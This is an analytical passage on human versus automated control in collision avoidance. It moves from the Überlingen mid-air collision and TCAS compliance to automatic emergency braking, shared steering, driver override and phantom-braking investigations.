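On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was flying cargo to Brussels with a crew of two. Everyone on board both aircraft died. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

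| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 s | The air traffic controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 s | The Tupolev starts to descend. At that moment its TCAS issues "climb, climb", and the Boeing's issues "descend, descend" |
| 33 s | A pilot in the Tupolev says "It says climb". The commander replies that the controller is guiding them down |
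| 29 s | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 s | The Boeing's TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 s | The Tupolev's TCAS issues "increase climb" |

The Boeing's crew began to follow the advisory within about two seconds. The Tupolev's commander received contradictory instructions from the automated system and the air traffic controller, and followed the controller's. The pilot who objected had no official role on that flight, and he did not insist.

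The crew's manual and training help explain the choice. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The pilots had attended a TCAS course without any simulator practice. The BFU suggests that the commander may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. Because the advisories were coordinated in this way, doing the opposite of what TCAS advised was more dangerous than not responding at all. Had the Tupolev stayed level, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet below.

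The BFU also blames the controller's late reaction and the Swiss air navigation company, which for years had tolerated a single controller handling traffic at quiet times of night. A person overruling a machine was therefore only one cause of the accident.

After the disaster, aviation authorities decided that TCAS takes precedence over air traffic control (Airbus, 2023). The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and prohibits them from manoeuvring in the opposite direction.

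### How often pilots follow the advice

Pilots do not always follow advisories, despite clear rules. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski studied radar data from nine million flight hours for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. By their classification, pilots followed only 38% of advisories and ignored or flew opposite to 58%. The share followed was markedly higher 12 seconds after the advisory, so part of the problem was that pilots responded slowly.

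Other figures are less alarming. Airbus's safety magazine cites an April 2021 edition of Eurocontrol's research, in which crews reacted correctly in 58.7% of cases. In another 29.8%, they changed course but did not reach the required target. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) again concluded that pilots often do not fly advisories correctly. Eurocontrol and IATA, the airlines' association, surveyed 3,800 pilots, and respondents said that only 15% of advisories were not followed. According to Eurocontrol and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, the main reason for not following them was that the pilots could see the other aircraft.

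The results depend heavily on how strictly researchers define a correct response, and pilots may overestimate their own compliance when they recall it. Pilots responded worst to advisories to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with these never exceeded 30% and that opposite reactions reached 22%. It also notes Eurocontrol's caveat that the study could not directly determine whether safety suffered.

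The aviation industry has responded by moving towards full automation. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European air traffic research programme, proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot because pilots often do not respond in the way TCAS was designed for. Airbus already offers this function. By September 2021, about a third of its A330s and A320-family aircraft had it, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wants pilots to keep the option of flying the manoeuvre by hand.

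### What carries over to cars

Most differences between aircraft and cars make intermediate automation harder on the road. Drivers have less time and training than pilots, and they may be looking at a phone when the car proposes a manoeuvre, with no earlier alert like TCAS's "traffic, traffic" to prepare them. TCAS proposes only vertical manoeuvres, usually through open sky, while a driver may have to brake or swerve either way between other road users.

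Cars also lack the coordination that justifies the pilots' strict rule. A pilot should obey the advice partly because the other aircraft is acting on the opposite advice. A child in the road receives no advice, so a driver who brakes when the car proposes a swerve does not necessarily make things worse.

Conflicting instructions can be a problem in cars too. A passenger may shout "stop" just as the car displays an arrow pointing left, and a driver who trusts the passenger more than the car will brake. Drivers, like many pilots, may also reject a proposal because they believe they can see the danger for themselves.

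The history of TCAS also shows a weakness in the argument for having a human check the car's decision. Some drivers will refuse good proposals if they are allowed to, but if they must always obey, their judgement adds nothing and the car might as well act by itself and save the response time. Requiring drivers to obey can still make sense where the car cannot carry out the manoeuvre or the law forbids it to, but the driver then carries out the decision without checking it.

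Fighter aircraft can combine a proposal with automatic action. Inagaki describes a ground-collision avoidance system that first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, perhaps because they are unconscious, the computer takes control and pulls up. On the ten-level scale, this is level 6.

A car could likewise propose a swerve and then brake by itself if the driver did nothing. By the earlier calculation, though, it would have enough room to stop from 100 km/h only if it proposed the swerve at least 2.7 seconds before impact.

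## When driver and car steer or brake at the same time

Full and intermediate automation are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because the driver often still has hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals when a car brakes or swerves by itself. The driver can therefore assist, resist or cancel the manoeuvre.

### Why braking inputs add up

If a driver presses the brake pedal too gently, the car can supply the rest of the braking, up to the limit of the tyres' grip. A driver at 50 km/h who brakes at only 4 m/s² for an obstacle 20 metres ahead will hit it at about 21 km/h. If AEB raises the deceleration to 8 m/s² after half a second, the car stops almost 5 metres short of the obstacle.

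The US standard for AEB covers drivers who brake too weakly as well as those who don't brake at all. According to the eCFR text, cars must avoid hitting a stationary or slower vehicle without the driver's help at up to 80 km/h. In the tests between 80 and 100 km/h, the tester always brakes too, so the standard relies on the driver to respond at the speeds where stopping is hardest.

Combined braking is common in lorries. *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour before and during real-world advanced emergency* (Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster, 2025) covers tens of thousands of automatic braking events in Volvo and Renault trucks in France and Germany. In 98% of those that reached full emergency braking, the driver was already braking when it began. Car drivers may respond less reliably. The paper cites a study of 2,000 passenger cars in which drivers did not brake at all in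 48% of automatic interventions, although that study counted even very brief ones.

A driver can also work against the brakes by pressing the accelerator. Schindler and colleagues examined 117 motorway events in which the driver had not braked before the collision warning. In about 31% of them, the driver kept the accelerator pressed after the warning, and in 2.6% the driver pressed it again later, possibly to override the system. The trucks had no cameras in the cab, so it is unclear whether these drivers disagreed with the warning or had not noticed the danger.

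### Why steering inputs can cancel out

If the driver steers left and the car steers right by the same amount, the two inputs cancel and the car goes straight into the obstacle. Even a driver who only grips the wheel in fright makes the swerve smaller.

In most cars, a mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, so an automatic swerve also turns the wheel in the driver's hands. The driver feels the force and can follow it or push against it. Researchers call this haptic shared control.

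The automation's motor pulls the steering wheel towards the angle that the swerve requires and, like a spring, pulls harder the further the wheel is from that angle. How far the wheel turns depends on how stiff this spring is compared with the driver's arms. If the arms hold the wheel straight with equal stiffness, the wheel turns only half as far as the swerve requires. If the motor is three times as stiff as the arms, the wheel turns three quarters of the way.

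Some cars have steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The car can then briefly decouple the steering wheel so that turning it has no effect. This prevents the driver from disrupting a good swerve, but it also means the driver cannot correct the steering if the car swerves wrongly.

| Design | Who starts the swerve | If the driver steers the other way |
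|---|---|---|
| Linked wheel, soft automation | The car | The driver can overpower the car fairly easily |
| Linked wheel, stiff automation | The car | The driver needs much more force |
| Decoupled wheel | The car | The car ignores the driver |
| Evasive steering assist | The driver | The car has nothing to add to until the driver swerves |

### Collisions with a soft, stiff or decoupled wheel

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared the three designs in which the car starts the swerve. The 48 participants, aged 20 to 30, drove a simulator at a constant 60 km/h, and neither they nor the car could brake. Occasionally, a pedestrian, a deer or a vehicle entered the road from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, about one second ahead. The car then swerved left by itself.

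Each design had its own group of 16 drivers. The stiff automation pulled about three times as hard as the soft automation. All drivers met eight obstacles that the car handled correctly. In the last run, the automation failed without warning. For half the drivers, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic although the lane was clear.

| Steering wheel | Collisions when the car swerved correctly | Collisions when the car failed to swerve | Collisions when the car swerved for no reason |
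|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Linked, stiff | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Linked, soft | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Drivers with the soft wheel hit 23% of the obstacles. The car would probably have avoided these without them, since the decoupled group hit none. The experimenters had told everyone that the automation would always switch on and help, so the drivers had little reason to disagree with the swerve, and many probably resisted it by reflex.

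The stiff wheel prevented most of these collisions, but it was almost as bad as the decoupled wheel when the car swerved for no reason. Drivers said they had recognised the mistake but could not overpower the steering in time. With the stiff wheel, the car also went beyond the edge of the road in some correct swerves. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that in these cases the drivers may have resisted at first and then suddenly let go.

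The differences in correct and false swerves are statistically significant, but those when the car failed to swerve could be due to chance. Drivers with the decoupled wheel did say they had relied on the car and reacted late or not at all, which fits the earlier evidence on supervising drivers. But they took no longer than the others to resume control after a successful swerve.

The experiment probably overstates how well drivers would correct errors on the road. The participants were young, had been advised to keep their hands on the wheel, and had met several obstacles within the previous hour or two. An ordinary driver might drive for years before the car first swerves automatically.

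### Guiding the driver past a motorcycle

Extra force on the wheel can also help drivers who are already steering the right way. Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control*, tested this with eight drivers in a moving simulator. The car was travelling at 105 km/h on a two-way road when a motorcycle entered its lane. Once the motorcycle was within 50 metres, the system steered towards the right edge of the lane. It also raised its motor's maximum torque fourfold, to 12 newton metres, which is about what a 6 kg weight would exert hanging from the rim of a wheel 40 cm across.

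| Outcome | Driver steering alone | Driver and car steering together |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 72 | 81 |
| Crashes with the motorcycle | 7 | 2 |
| Near misses (within 0.2 m) | 28 | 16 |
| Car left the road completely | 1 | 0 |

Both crashes with shared steering involved the same driver. With so few people, one unusual driver can change the result considerably. The difference in the distance that drivers kept from the motorcycle was not statistically significant. Each driver also met the motorcycle about ten times under each condition, so it must have quickly stopped surprising them.

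In a second test, the same drivers tried to overtake a truck when another vehicle was coming towards them. The system stiffened the wheel to guide them back into their lane. Near misses fell from 26 in 46 events without the system to 13 in 41 with it, and nobody hit the oncoming vehicle in either condition. One driver left the road completely while the system was helping, which did not happen without it.

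Drivers rated the support as useful in both tests, though some found the sudden force in the motorcycle test unpleasant. Despite their favourable results, Marcano and colleagues plan to move to steering without a mechanical link, because the conflict at the wheel was sometimes unsafe and uncomfortable when the car needed a lot of force.

### Waiting for the driver to begin

Evasive steering assist avoids much of this conflict by adding force only in the direction the driver has chosen. This can compensate when a driver swerves too timidly. If the assistance raises the sideways acceleration from 3 to 5 m/s², the car moves 2 metres sideways in 0.89 seconds instead of 1.15. At 100 km/h, a car covers 7 metres in the 0.26 seconds saved.

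The assistance cannot make up for the time lost before the driver starts to steer. At 100 km/h, a driver who starts one second before impact will avoid the obstacle only with this help. A driver who starts half a second before impact will hit it even with the help, and a driver who doesn't steer because they are reading a message gets no help.

When the driver chooses the direction, the car may also have to respond to a bad choice. If the driver swerves towards a cyclist, adding steering force could make the crash worse, but withholding it leaves the driver without the expected help. A car that checks the space beside it could help only in safe directions, but it would then need much of the sensing that an automatic swerve requires.

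Marcano and colleagues' system began to steer whether or not the driver had moved, so it is not evasive steering assist. Their crash counts therefore provide little evidence of how well a system works when it waits for the driver.

### How often drivers interrupt the car

When a car that is driving itself suddenly brakes or swerves, the driver has to decide whether to take over. *Do you trust me?* (2023) reports a test-track experiment on this with 36 people aged 30 to 75. They first spent about two hours on public roads, mostly in a car that seemed to drive itself while an experimenter steered it from the back seat.

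On the test track, the car was following another vehicle at 72 km/h when a cardboard box came into view. The car either braked to a stop or swerved around the box, at about 0.3 *g* (3 m/s²). Of the 34 people with usable video, only two cancelled the manoeuvre, one during braking and one during a swerve. Both pressed the brake pedal and stayed safe. Eleven people reached for the steering wheel. Twelve had been looking away from the road just before the manoeuvre, and none of them intervened.

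*Human Factors of Driving Automation* (Britten and Hankey, 2023), a report on the same experiment, concludes that about 0.3 *g* is appropriate for such manoeuvres because it does not lead to unsafe interventions. Two interventions among 34 people are too few to show this, since the true share who would intervene could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. The participants also knew that someone in the back seat had a second set of controls, which may have reassured them.

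A limit of 0.3 *g* would make many emergency manoeuvres useless anyway. At 3 m/s², a car needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but the child behind the parked cars comes into view only 22 metres away.

Drivers interrupted more often in simulators. *Do you trust me?* summarises a study by Becker and colleagues in which another vehicle cut in and the car braked hard. Drivers took over in 15.7% to 25.5% of cases, and some of these interventions led to collisions. In a study by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half of the drivers interrupted the car while it was bringing itself to a safe state. In two other studies, Roche and colleagues required drivers to take over during a critical manoeuvre. The drivers tended to brake too hard or change lanes unnecessarily when the car was braking, and to leave their lane or hit the obstacle when it was changing lanes.

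Many interruptions do no harm, so these percentages don't measure how often drivers ruined a good manoeuvre. Bhardwaj and colleagues came closest to measuring that, and found collisions in 23% of correct swerves with the soft wheel and 5% with the stiff one. But their drivers had their hands on the wheel when the swerve began, whereas someone reading in a self-driving car may not touch the wheel until the danger has passed.

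### Learning the system over a month

Drivers may resist less once they know what the car is doing. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) tested 42 drivers in a simulator once a week for four weeks. The drivers had to overtake slower vehicles on a motorway at 80 km/h. Sometimes another vehicle was beside them or approaching quickly from behind.

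The system responded in one of two ways when a driver began a dangerous lane change. If the driver could in principle see the other vehicle, the steering wheel stiffened and an alarm sounded, but the driver could still steer against the resistance. If the vehicle was entirely in the blind spot, the car decoupled the steering wheel and steered away by itself.

| Week | Support | Crashes in 168 dangerous lane changes | Average largest steering angle |
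|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 77 | 5.7° |
| 2 | System, with a two-page explanation | 26 | 10.3° |
| 3 | System, after 30 minutes with an illustrated manual | 8 | 2.9° |
| 4 | System, after 30 minutes of practical training | 0 | 2.3° |

Crashes fell by two thirds when drivers first used the system, but the drivers also turned the wheel further than they had without it. Muslim and Itoh attribute the extra steering to a poor understanding of what the system was doing. The steering became much calmer in the following weeks.

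The blind-spot cases show that drivers keep some influence when the wheel is decoupled. In the second week, 9 of the 42 drivers crashed in these cases because they still controlled the car's speed. Nobody crashed in the fourth week, but 18 drivers had near-crashes.

The training may not explain all of the later improvement. Everyone completed the four weeks in the same order, and no comparison group kept driving without the system or used it without training. Drivers may have learned to expect a vehicle in the next lane. They also could not see or feel a crash in the simulator, and the researchers counted any time to collision below one second as a crash.

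Even if the training caused the improvement, the training would be hard to repeat outside a laboratory. Muslim and Itoh say it is unclear how ordinary drivers could get such intensive training. The results from the second week are probably a better guide to what happens when someone buys a car and reads a few pages about it.

### The rules on override and off switches

An override cancels one intervention, while an off switch disables the system until it comes back on. According to UNECE, the UN regulation on AEB in cars requires that the driver be able to take control "at any time through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. The EUR-Lex text for heavy vehicles has the same wording and applies it to both the warning and the braking.

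Software cannot easily detect whether a driver's input is "conscious". A car can measure how far and how fast a pedal moves, but a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake may produce the same signal as one who wants to cancel the braking. A startled jerk of the wheel can also look like the start of a deliberate swerve. Requiring a stronger input keeps the car braking for more drivers who need help, but also makes it ignore more drivers who are right to object.

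Regulators are reconsidering these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records a UN discussion in which France brought up false activations and driver intervention. OICA, the international carmakers' association, replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking. In January 2026, the UN working group approved a proposal by Germany and Japan for an informal group to revise the regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *AEBS*, 2026).

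The US standard has no separate requirement for override. In its tests behind another vehicle, the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on. A car can therefore pass without being tested on what it does when a driver keeps the accelerator pressed.

The standard is much stricter about off switches. It prohibits any control that puts AEB into a mode that doesn't meet the requirements, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing, some off-road settings and other systems that interfere with AEB. AEB must normally return to its full default setting each time the driver starts the car. Carmakers asked to be allowed to add a manual off switch, but NHTSA refused in November 2024, saying the rule already addressed their concerns.

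The UN rules are less strict about switching AEB off. One 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs covers cars in which turning off stability control, a system that helps prevent skids, also turns off AEB. It would require the driver to take at least two deliberate actions, so that pressing one button could not turn off emergency braking.

### Whether override keeps the benefits of both designs

In principle, a car that acts at once but lets the driver override it combines the speed of full automation with human judgement. This works only if drivers mostly override bad manoeuvres and leave good ones alone.

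Bhardwaj and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate the trade-off for steering. Let *p* be the share of automatic swerves that the car makes for no reason. Then

collision rate with a soft wheel = 0.23 × (1 − *p*) + 0.38 × *p*

collision rate with a stiff wheel = 0.05 × (1 − *p*) + 0.88 × *p*.

The two rates are equal when *p* is about 0.26, so the soft wheel, which is easier to override, does better only if more than about a quarter of the car's swerves are false. The threshold is almost the same when the soft wheel is compared with the decoupled wheel.

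This threshold is very rough, since each group experienced only eight false swerves. It would be lower if false swerves caused worse crashes, which is plausible when they lead into oncoming traffic, and higher if many of them went into an empty lane. But a car that swerved for no reason close to a quarter of the time would be unfit for sale, so easy override looks like a poor way to make automatic swerving safer.

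Bhardwaj and colleagues propose varying the stiffness so that the car steers firmly when it is confident about the danger and gently when it is not. This would help in doubtful cases, but a car that confidently mistook a shadow for a pedestrian would swerve firmly, just when the driver most needs to overpower it.

Drivers may also be too slow to override the car. The two drivers who cancelled a manoeuvre on the test track pressed the brake 2.3 and 3.0 seconds after it had begun. The two-metre swerve in the earlier example takes 0.89 seconds, so it would already have been over. Drivers with their hands on the wheel can react faster, as those who corrected false swerves in the simulator did, but they have little time to judge whether the car is right.

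There is a better case for letting the driver override the car when it brakes than when it swerves. A full stop from 100 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds, so the driver may have time to notice that the road is clear and press the accelerator. A frightened driver who brakes also helps the car to stop, whereas one who grips the wheel can prevent it from swerving.

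## False activations and who should have the final say

A car that brakes or swerves by itself will sometimes do so when there is no danger, and these false activations can cause crashes. Full automation therefore has to prevent enough extra crashes to make up for the ones it causes.

### The errors a car can make

The model by Inagaki and Sheridan that compared warnings with automatic braking also covers the car's mistakes. In it, the car first judges whether the traffic is dangerous. If it finds a danger, it checks whether the driver is braking and steps in only if it detects no braking.

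As before, *D* is the probability that the car detects a real danger, *N* the probability that it detects the driver's inaction, and *R* the probability that a warned driver starts to respond. In addition, *E* is the probability that the car classifies a safe situation as dangerous, and *M* the probability that it fails to detect braking that the driver has already begun.

| Situation | Outcome | Probability with a warning | Probability with automatic braking |
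|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, driver not braking | Car prevents a crash | *D* × *N* × *R* | *D* × *N* |
| Danger, driver already braking | Car gives needless help | *D* × *M* | *D* × *M* |
| No danger, driver not braking | Car warns or brakes falsely | *E* × *N* | *E* × *N* |

Needless help is a minor problem. A car can easily measure whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal, so *M* is small, and extra braking only makes the car stop more sharply than the driver intended. False activations in safe traffic matter much more, because stopping unnecessarily can do more harm than a false warning.

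Even a small *E* can lead to many false activations, because a car meets far more safe situations than dangerous ones. If one in 10,000 of the situations it classifies is an emergency, and it classifies 99.9% of the safe ones correctly, the car will intervene wrongly about ten times for every emergency, even with *N* at 0.99.

### How many false brakings are too many

Inagaki and Sheridan did not work out how many false brakings would cancel the benefit of automatic braking, but their model needs only one more number for this. Let *c* be the probability that a false braking causes a crash comparable to the ones that the system prevents. If false warnings cause no crashes, then

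break-even number of false brakings per emergency = *D* × *N* × (1 − *R*) ÷ *c*.

These values are made up to illustrate the formula. Suppose the car recognises both the danger and the driver's inaction in 90% of emergencies, and 60% of warned drivers respond in time. In 100 emergencies, automatic braking prevents 90 crashes and a warning prevents 54, a difference of 36. If 1% of false brakings cause a comparable crash, 3,600 of them would cause 36 crashes. Automatic braking therefore does better if there are fewer than 36 false brakings per emergency.

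| Change to the example | Break-even number per emergency |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Car recognises 50% of emergencies | 20 |
| Car recognises 99% of emergencies | 40 |
| 20% of warned drivers respond in time | 72 |
| 90% of warned drivers respond in time | 9 |
| 0.1% of false brakings cause a comparable crash | 360 |
| 10% of false brakings cause a comparable crash | 3.6 |

Recognising more emergencies barely changes the break-even once the car recognises most of them. The share of drivers who respond in time has a larger effect, and it depends on how suddenly the danger appears. Almost no driver could respond in time to the child behind the parked cars, which raises the break-even to about 90. If 95% of drivers would respond in time to the adult in plain view, the break-even falls to 4.5.

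The largest uncertainty is in *c*, which could plausibly vary by a factor of ten or more, depending on how closely other vehicles follow and how severe the resulting crashes are. A rear-end collision at a low closing speed usually does less harm than hitting a pedestrian. If it does a tenth as much, ten such collisions count as one pedestrian crash, and the break-even rises from 36 to 360.

False swerves are far more dangerous than false braking. In the simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the car swerved into oncoming traffic for no reason, and three to eight of the eight drivers in each group crashed. With *c* at three in eight, the break-even is just under one false swerve per emergency. On real roads, many false swerves would go into an empty lane, so the average risk should be lower. But a car accurate enough for automatic braking may still make too many mistakes for automatic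 swerving.

For braking, drivers are likely to lose patience well before the system reaches the break-even rate of 36 false brakings per emergency. For someone who drives 15,000 km a year and has one such emergency every 100,000 km, that rate would mean more than five false brakings a year. Some drivers would switch the system off if they could, and it would then no longer help them in a real emergency. In the example, automatic braking loses its whole advantage over warnings once 40% of drivers have switched it off, even if false brakings never cause a crash.

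Drivers can also stop trusting a system that only warns. If repeated false warnings reduce the share of drivers who respond in time from 60% to 40%, the break-even for automatic braking rises from 36 to 54. A fair comparison therefore has to include the loss of trust in both designs.

### Waiting for better evidence

A car can reduce false activations by tracking an obstacle for longer before it acts, but a warning has to come early enough for the driver to respond. If the driver needs one second, a car that brakes on its own can use that second to keep tracking the obstacle, which gives a camera taking 30 pictures a second time for 30 more.

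The table above gives both designs the same *E*, which is correct if they decide at the same moment. If each decides as late as it can, automatic braking should make fewer false judgements.

Itoh, in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, describes a simulator experiment on when to warn drivers. Distracted drivers followed a vehicle that sometimes braked at 0.65 *g* (6.4 m/s²). Without warnings, they hit it in 10 of 200 events. They had no collisions when a formula based on stopping distance set the timing of the warning, and three when the warning came at the moment each driver usually braked.

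The formula prevented more crashes, but it also made drivers brake earlier than they needed to. Itoh suggests that they had begun to wait for the alarm instead of judging the danger, which would put them at risk if it failed. Drivers kept closer to their usual habits when the alarm's timing matched their own braking. Each condition had ten collisions or fewer, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much the later warning reduces safety.

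A car can warn the driver early on weak evidence and brake later on stronger evidence, as the AEB systems described earlier do. Automatic braking is unnecessary if the driver responds to the warning, and the car has time to detect a false alarm before it brakes.

No single threshold will satisfy everyone. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that drivers differ in skill and in what they consider risky, so a warning that seems sensible to one may seem absurd to another. They also expect engineers to prefer extra false alarms to missed dangers. That preference makes sense when the system only sounds a warning, but it is harder to justify when the car brakes sharply to a stop on a motorway.

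### Complaints about phantom braking

Drivers often call automatic braking without an apparent reason "phantom braking". In 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints, six of which involved a crash (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). According to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2022), the agency began investigating Teslas in the same month because drivers said the cars could stop for no reason.

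Carrier Management (2024) reported that the Honda investigation had grown to 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 1,294 reports from the agency's own files, so probably many of the others came through Honda. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers two more Honda models, the Insight and the Passport.

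| Vehicles under investigation | Date | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reported crashes | Reports per 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord and CR-V | February 2022 | 1.73 million | 278 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Tesla | February 2022 | 416,000 | 354 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | April 2024 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 1.0 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | January 2025 | 295,000 | 475 | 3 | 1.6 |

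These figures do not show how often the cars brake falsely. Many drivers never report a brief, harmless braking, while news of an investigation can prompt others to complain about incidents from years ago. The 2022 and 2024 figures for the Accord and CR-V are also hard to compare, because by 2024 the investigation covered later model years and the 2022 count did not include reports from Honda. To calculate a rate, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars had driven and how many false brakings went unreported.

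The investigations do allow a rough check on *c*, the chance that a false braking causes a crash. Crashes make up 1.6% of the reports on the Accord and CR-V, 0.6% of those on the Insight and Passport, and none of those on the Teslas. The 1% in the example is therefore in the right range for reported events. It is probably too high for all false brakings, since a driver who has crashed has more reason to report it. The figures also rely on what people alleged, so some of the crashes may have had another cause.

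The harm can still be serious. One Honda owner, quoted by Carrier Management, said the car stopped completely on an interstate and another vehicle hit it from behind, injuring two people. An average of one crash per hundred false brakings combines events like this with false brakings on empty roads, where there is nobody to hit the car.

It can also be hard to establish whether an activation was false. According to NHTSA, Honda said some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. But many owners said dealers either could not reproduce the problem or told them the car was working normally. A car may brake for something the driver did not see or did not consider dangerous. Without a recording of what the sensors detected, this is hard to tell apart from a fault.

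Both Honda investigations reached an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must complete before it can demand a recall. In a separate class action over the Accord and CR-V, a jury decided in Honda's favour after eight years of litigation, according to *Honda's Phantom Braking Legal Battle Is Finally Over After Nearly A Decade*. The verdict did not establish how often the cars brake for no reason. Honda said in a statement carried by the Miami Herald (2026) that the allegations did not reflect the "common real-world performance" of its system. That could be true even if the system sometimes fails, because a rare fault can still affect thousands of drivers in a fleet of 3 million cars.

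The US standard for AEB includes two tests for false activation, but a few track runs cannot reveal an error that occurs once in tens of thousands of kilometres.

### Trying to cancel a false braking

False braking would cause fewer crashes if drivers could reliably cancel it by pressing the accelerator. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes a simulator experiment in which most drivers failed to do so.

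The 32 participants were supervising a car with Level 2 automation when its emergency braking activated for no reason. Twenty-five of them could not override it with the accelerator. Sixteen participants had received the kind of information that real car manuals contain, and at least nine of them failed to override the braking.

Pressing the accelerator is the opposite of what drivers normally do when something suddenly goes wrong. A driver who feels the car brake hard may assume it has detected a real danger, and may even press the brake pedal to help. Checking that the road is clear takes time, and the car keeps slowing in the meantime.

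A driver may have enough time to cancel a false braking but still not think of the right action, which weakens the argument that being able to override automatic braking makes it safe. More practice might help, but most owners would have no opportunity to get it. Reducing false activations is therefore more dependable than expecting drivers to correct them.

### When the car stops the driver from acting

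So far, the danger has come from a driver who fails to brake. A driver can also begin a dangerous manoeuvre, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching. The car can respond in three ways:

- It can warn the driver.
- It can make the steering wheel heavier, so that the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. Inagaki and Sheridan call this soft protection.
- It can ignore or cancel the driver's steering for a while, which they call hard protection.

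Let *A* be the probability that the car detects the attempted lane change, *D* the probability that it recognises the danger, and *B* the probability that the driver gives up the manoeuvre. Inagaki and Sheridan then get

probability that a warning or soft protection prevents the crash = *A* × *D* × *B*

probability that hard protection prevents it = *A* × *D*.

*B* can differ between a warning and a heavier wheel. With made-up values of 0.9 for both *A* and *D*, hard protection prevents 81% of these crashes. If 80% of drivers give up when the wheel gets heavier, soft protection prevents 65%.

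This judgement is harder for the car than deciding whether to brake, because it has to predict what the driver will do. Frequent glances at the side mirror are one clue, but a driver may look several times and stay in the lane, so the car will sometimes wrongly predict a lane change. A warning would then be annoying, whereas a driver who does not turn the wheel may never notice that it has become harder to turn.

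If the car wrongly classifies the next lane as occupied, hard protection prevents a safe lane change. The driver can push through the resistance of soft protection or ignore a warning. Hard protection therefore prevents the most crashes but is also the worst option when the car is wrong.

### What drivers accept

*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) tested warnings and automatic action on ten students in a moving simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h on a motorway while doing a simple sum every three seconds, which made it harder to anticipate the traffic.

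In one scenario, a closure ahead forced the students to change lanes just as a faster car entered their blind spot. With automatic action, the car cancelled their steering to stay in its lane. In another scenario, a vehicle cut in front of them and braked sharply, and with automatic action, their own car braked. Each student faced each scenario twice with every kind of support.

| Danger | Crashes without support | Crashes with a spoken warning | Crashes with automatic action |
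|---|---|---|---|
| Faster car in the blind spot | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Vehicle cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The students accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning. They were significantly less willing to accept a blocked lane change than a warning (*p* = 0.018), although they rated the two as equally effective. Inagaki and Itoh therefore favoured the warning for the lane change and automatic action for the sudden braking.

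*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), which appears to be a fuller account of the same work, found that people accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. Inagaki and Sheridan's related explanation is that people are happy for a machine to do what they have failed to do but dislike being stopped from doing what they want.

These results probably make the support look better than it would be on the road. The simulated car never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so nobody experienced false braking or lost a safe chance to change lanes. Everyone also drove without support first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. Ten students aged 21 to 24 are too few to show how drivers in general would react.

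Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, instead tried soft protection, which makes the steering wheel heavier. Itoh gives crash counts for 40 lane changes, ten in each of four traffic situations. Without support, 18 of the 40 ended in a crash, compared with 4 with a warning and 2 with the heavier steering wheel. All four crashes with a warning happened in the one situation where every driver without support had crashed.

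The two crashes with the heavier wheel happened when one vehicle was hidden in the blind spot and another was visible in the mirror. Itoh suggests that the driver thought the wheel was resisting because of the visible vehicle, decided there was enough room, and steered against the resistance. The car had correctly indicated that the lane change was dangerous, but not why.

A car that proposes a manoeuvre could cause the same misunderstanding. A driver who looks in the mirror and sees an apparently free lane may reject an arrow that proposes braking. Showing which vehicle is the problem would help, but the driver needs time to understand it, so it suits a lane change on a motorway better than an emergency with one second left.

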